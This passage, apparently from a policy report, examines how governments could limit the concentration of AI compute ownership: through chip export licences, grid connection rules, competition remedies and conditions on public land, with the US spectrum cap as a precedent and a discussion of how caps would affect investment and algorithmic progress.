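Google has roughly 5 million, about 280 times as many. India's 45,000 chips would be less than 1% of Google's holding even if all were H100s. Either government could divide its chips equally without noticeably changing the world's HHI.

To reach private compute, a government has to attach conditions to something else that the owners need from it, or use its power to regulate them. There are four main routes:

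| Route | Power used | Condition it could carry | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | National security law | A limit on chips per country or company | The US has dropped such limits and now restricts computing for Chinese companies |
| Electricity connections | Regulation of power grids | A deadline for building, with loss of place in the queue | US grid operators have proposed new rules and await a decision |
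| Competition remedies | Merger control and laws against abuse of dominance | Equal access for customers, or separation of cloud and AI businesses | The EU opened investigations of two cloud companies in November 2025 |
| Subsidies and public land | The government's rights as funder or landlord | A share of chip-hours for small users | The US offers federal land for data centres |

### Chip export licences

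In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses US exports, set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), its own measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has about 16,000 TPP, going by the conversion in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

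Eighteen close allies had no national cap. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, whether as large as India or as small as Iceland, got 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval up to that amount and refusal above it.

Companies could also get their own allocations, which didn't count towards the country's, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They first had to meet demanding security and ownership standards. An approved US cloud company could then place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country, as long as it kept at least half in the United States.

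A percentage limit like this lets the largest companies hold the most compute in a country. Google's limit would be 350,000 H100-equivalents (7% of 5 million), seven times the allocation that all unapproved buyers in the country had to share. The rule might have spread compute among countries, but it would have let one foreign company hold most of the compute in many of them.

The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Nvidia and AMD had argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese chips, and the European Commission objected to the "second-tier status" of some EU members (ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). The administration planned to negotiate access country by country instead (Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports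 for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*).

BIS formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced its limit on remote computing for Chinese companies. The new rule is already in force, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The BIS rule has two features that a compute cap could copy, although it sets no quota for countries or for companies in general. Data centres that work as a single pool count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting its chips among several sites (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The rule also applies to chips after their sale. If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs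 a licence.

The new rule could increase concentration in some places. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports to BIS every month. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a Brazilian start-up, but not to an American cloud company's Brazilian subsidiary.

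BIS may also lack the power to regulate rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and that Congress hasn't passed the bill BIS supported to change the law. A licence condition meant to help small companies would be harder still to defend, because the law that authorises these licences is about national security and foreign policy.

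Export licences can spread compute among other countries, but they aren't required for chips installed in the United States, where most AI compute ends up. They therefore can't limit how much compute Google or Microsoft holds there.

### Electricity connections

A data centre developer in the United States usually applies to connect to the electricity grid, and the grid operator studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load. Developers often apply in several places at once or before they have a site, which makes the queue longer for everyone else.

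A rule that developers lose their place in the queue for grid power if they miss a deadline imposes a use requirement before the chips arrive. Suppose a grid has 600 megawatts to spare and one developer reserves all of it. The developer has to pay a deposit, secure land within six months and start building within eighteen. If it misses a date, the capacity goes to the next applicant. This removes speculators, but it favours developers that can afford to buy land and order equipment early.

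The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or change their rules for very large users. All six have proposed changes, including deposits and proof that a project is ready to go ahead, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and the eastern states, wants to study new power stations and large users in a single 12-month process. It lists speculative requests among the problems it wants to solve. The process would cover sites of 50 MW or more, and PJM expects to open applications in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026)).

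50 MW is enough for roughly 36,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling. Small AI companies don't build on that scale, so queue rules would help them only if the new data centres had to rent to them. A regulator could, for example, give earlier connection dates to developers that reserve 10% of their chips for small customers.

In October 2026 FERC rejected an earlier PJM plan to cut off large new users first in a shortage if they hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A rule that treated two identical data centres differently because of who owned them would probably meet the same objection. FERC did let PJM keep a register of large users (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan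 aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*), which could help a compute regulator find large clusters.

States have more freedom over what customers pay. Ohio's largest utility has a tariff that acts as a holding charge on electricity. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. After the tariff took effect, the utility's queue reportedly fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of the requests were speculative. The freed capacity went to whoever could sign a 12-year commitment, so the charge reduced hoarding without favouring small developers.

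Developers can also avoid the queue by generating their own power off the grid, as Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) describes. This costs a lot upfront, so the richest companies would find it easiest to avoid conditions attached to grid connections.

### Competition remedies

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). Competition authorities can block a merger, forbid a dominant company from abusing its position, and sometimes order it to sell part of its business. In *Compute and Antitrust*, Belfield argues that these authorities have paid too little attention to compute.

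A duty of non-discrimination would require a cloud company to offer similar customers the same terms. Supporters point to evidence that cloud companies favour businesses they have invested in. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* reports a US Federal Trade Commission finding that cloud companies prioritised large companies they had invested in over smaller start-ups when allocating scarce chips.

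Equal terms can produce very unequal results. Suppose a provider has 40,000 chips and orders for 400,000, and fills a tenth of every order. A developer that ordered 200,000 chips gets 20,000, while a start-up that ordered 64 gets six, which may be too few for its work. Both customers also have a reason to order more than they need. Microsoft's minimum order of 1,000 Blackwell chips could also exclude most start-ups, even if it applied to every customer. An access duty therefore needs to reserve a share of chips for small orders, or at least ban large minimum orders.

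Separation would go further. If Google had to spin off its cloud business with half its compute, one holder with 25% of the world total would become two with 12.5% each:

0.25² − 2 × 0.125² = 0.031

That would cut the world's HHI from roughly 0.12–0.16 to 0.09–0.13, a large effect for a single decision. But it would do little to spread the use of compute if the new company rented most of its chips to OpenAI or Anthropic.

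The main obstacle is that being large isn't illegal. Authorities generally have to show that a merger would harm competition or that a dominant company has abused its position, and a company that grows by buying chips on the open market has neither merged nor abused its position.

Investigations are also slow. The UK's competition authority spent nearly two years investigating cloud services, then recommended in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft be investigated further. That November, the European Commission opened investigations into whether the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers should apply to the two companies' cloud services. Those rules mostly require fair dealing and easier switching between providers, and they don't limit how many chips a company may own.

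### Subsidies and public land

Conditions on public support have the firmest legal basis of the four, because a company that doesn't like them can refuse the support. In January 2025 President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease sites for AI data centres, as Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes. President Trump revoked the order in July but continued to offer federal land.

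A lease could require the developer to reserve part of its capacity for small users. Suppose a company builds a data centre with 100,000 chips on public land and has to rent out 5,000 of them at half the market price of $3 an hour. If it could otherwise have rented them all at the full price, the condition costs it:

5,000 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $65.7 million a year

The reserved chips would be enough for 312 of Korea's smallest allocations. But the company will accept only if the site, with any tax relief and faster permits, is worth at least $65.7 million a year more to it than its best alternative.

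In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) notes that a few buyers can be large enough to influence how a region plans its electricity supply while still being free to build elsewhere. That freedom limits what one state or country can demand. Governments could ask for more if they agreed on minimum conditions instead of competing for the same data centre. Marciniak also wants them to check whether a project would go ahead without public support. If it would, the government is paying for a reserved share with money it could have spent renting chips for small users directly.

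### The US spectrum cap

None of these routes sets a general limit on what a company may hold. The closest precedent for one is the cap the FCC once placed on US radio spectrum. From 1994, no mobile carrier could hold more than 45 MHz of the roughly 180 MHz available for mobile service in an area, so at least four carriers were needed to use all of it.

Carriers complained that the cap kept them from expanding and launching new services. The FCC raised it to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, then abolished it from January 2003. After that it reviewed each deal separately.

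A series of mergers followed. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, and Verizon bought Alltel in 2009. The FCC calculated that the average HHI of local mobile markets, based on subscribers, rose from 0.215 in 2003 to 0.285 in 2008, which is equivalent to a drop from 4.7 equal-sized carriers to 3.5.

Repeal made some of these mergers easier, but it isn't the only possible cause. Carriers also wanted national networks, and regulators could have blocked the deals without a cap, as they did when AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011. But case-by-case review depends more on who is in charge than a cap does. The advocacy group Public Knowledge complains in *Chairman Carr Completely Restructures the Wireless Market* that the FCC has recently stopped trying to preserve competing networks and now cares mainly about how intensively carriers use spectrum. EchoStar's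 forced sales were part of that change.

Small carriers have tried to bring the cap back. RCR Wireless (2009) published an argument that one such proposal, a 110 MHz limit, could stop some rural carriers from getting spectrum they needed and wouldn't make large carriers build networks on their unused spectrum. In 2013 the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division backed limits for a coming auction (PYMNTS's *Baer wants caps on spectrum division*). The FCC eventually reserved part of that auction for carriers with little low-frequency spectrum instead of imposing a cap.

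The US spectrum cap is an imperfect precedent for compute for two reasons. The government controls who may use spectrum and could write the cap into its licences, whereas a cap on chips that companies already own would almost certainly need a new law. The total amount of spectrum also changes slowly, so a limit in megahertz could stay the same for years. The total number of chips changes quickly, so a cap would have to be a percentage, and the regulator would need to know the total, which can currently only be estimated.

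### The case against a cap

Large holders often use compute more efficiently, and their customers benefit. A cloud company pools the demand of thousands of users, so it needs fewer chips than those users would need separately. It also spreads the cost of engineers, networks and spare parts over far more chips. Start-ups can rent by the hour without paying for any of this upfront, which Discourse Magazine cites as a reason not to regulate the cloud. A cap that broke up or shrank cloud companies could raise prices for the small users it was meant to help.

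A cap could also reduce investment. A company that has reached its limit has no reason to build another data centre, even if customers are waiting, and one that expects to reach it may plan smaller sites. In a shortage like the one in 2026, small users may gain more from extra supply than from a fairer division of existing compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, so an American cap would restrain the leaders but not their foreign rivals. A rival government could meanwhile concentrate its chips in one project, as Korea plans to do. If AI proves decisive for military or economic power, losing the lead could matter far more than how evenly American companies share their chips.

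### Higher caps and limits on new chips

The argument from scale is weakest against a high cap. Owners worldwide held about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 20% cap would have allowed each of them 4 million. That is more than twice what OpenAI, the largest user among the leading developers, was using for all its research, training and customers. Only Google, with 25%, was above the cap, and reducing its share to 20% would lower the HHI by at most 0.0225. A cap this high would therefore sacrifice little scale, but it would also do little to limit concentration, apart from stopping any owner from growing much larger.

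A limit on purchases of new chips would reduce concentration more, without taking any chips from their owners. Suppose no company may buy more than 10% of each year's new chips, and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The top five holders' combined share falls from 71% to at most 58% after one year and 53% after two. Google's share falls from 25% to about 12% in two years, but its stock more than triples because it can still buy 10% of a fast-growing supply.

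Whether this reduces investment depends on who buys the chips that the five can't. Set today's world stock at 100 units. Without a limit, the five would buy 106.5 of next year's 150 new units. With it, they can buy only 75, which leaves 31.5 for others:

| Share of the 31.5 units that others buy | World stock after a year | Top five's share | Everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on purchases | 250 | 71% | 72.5 |
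| All | 250 | 58% | 104 |
| Half | 234 | 62% | 88 |
| None | 218.5 | 67% | 72.5 |

In the last row, the top five's share falls, but nobody else gains any chips. A regulator that looked only at shares would count this as progress, even though the world would have 13% less compute.

During a shortage, the outcome in the second row is the most likely in the short term. Chip makers sell nearly everything they can produce, so a chip that Google can't buy will probably go to someone else. Over several years the result is less certain, because chip makers rely on large customers' commitments when they decide to build factories, and smaller buyers may not be able to make such commitments. The top five could also rent chips from the new buyers or buy them through fronts, so the limit would have to cover long leases and count holders under common control as one.

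If others do buy the chips, the limit doesn't reduce the country's total, which answers part of the argument about foreign rivals. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that concentration is also a risk in that rivalry. Entrenched incumbents could stifle American innovation and leave the country behind China, which has strong reasons to look for disruptive new methods. This is plausible if progress comes from many teams trying different ideas, but less convincing if it comes mainly from the largest training runs, which only a few holders can afford.

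### How caps would affect algorithmic progress

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bears on that question, though it examined much lower caps. It compares international agreements that AI safety researchers have proposed to limit compute, whoever owns the chips, so that no one can build dangerous systems. Two would ban computing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second respectively, which is very roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Another would require licensing or monitoring starting at just 16 H100s.

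The effect of such caps depends partly on how much compute researchers need to discover better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the total number of operations in the paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

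A project can need a lot of hardware at once even if it uses little total computation. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of peak speed could do that in about a day. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took hardly any operations, but testing it required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

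Barnett then counted how many of the innovations fell under various caps. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This result does not help Barnett's own case for caps, which favours trading some speed for safety.

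However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount of computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed grew about twofold. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. Most public programmes offer one laboratory far fewer than that, but a 20% cap on ownership would have allowed a single holder 4,000 times as many in 2025.

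The study probably understates the compute needed for innovation. It counts published experiments, not the failed ones before them or the later tests at larger scale. It also leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything after a model's initial training, where developers now spend much more compute than they used to. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, and might look for methods that need less of it.

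Barnett also asks only whether each experiment would have fitted under a cap, not how many could have run at once. A company with a million chips can test thousands of ideas in the time a small laboratory tests one. A laboratory that discovers a better method on eight chips still doesn't have enough chips to train a leading model with that method. Small allocations can therefore let many more people contribute to AI research while the most capable models still come from the few companies with enough chips to train them.
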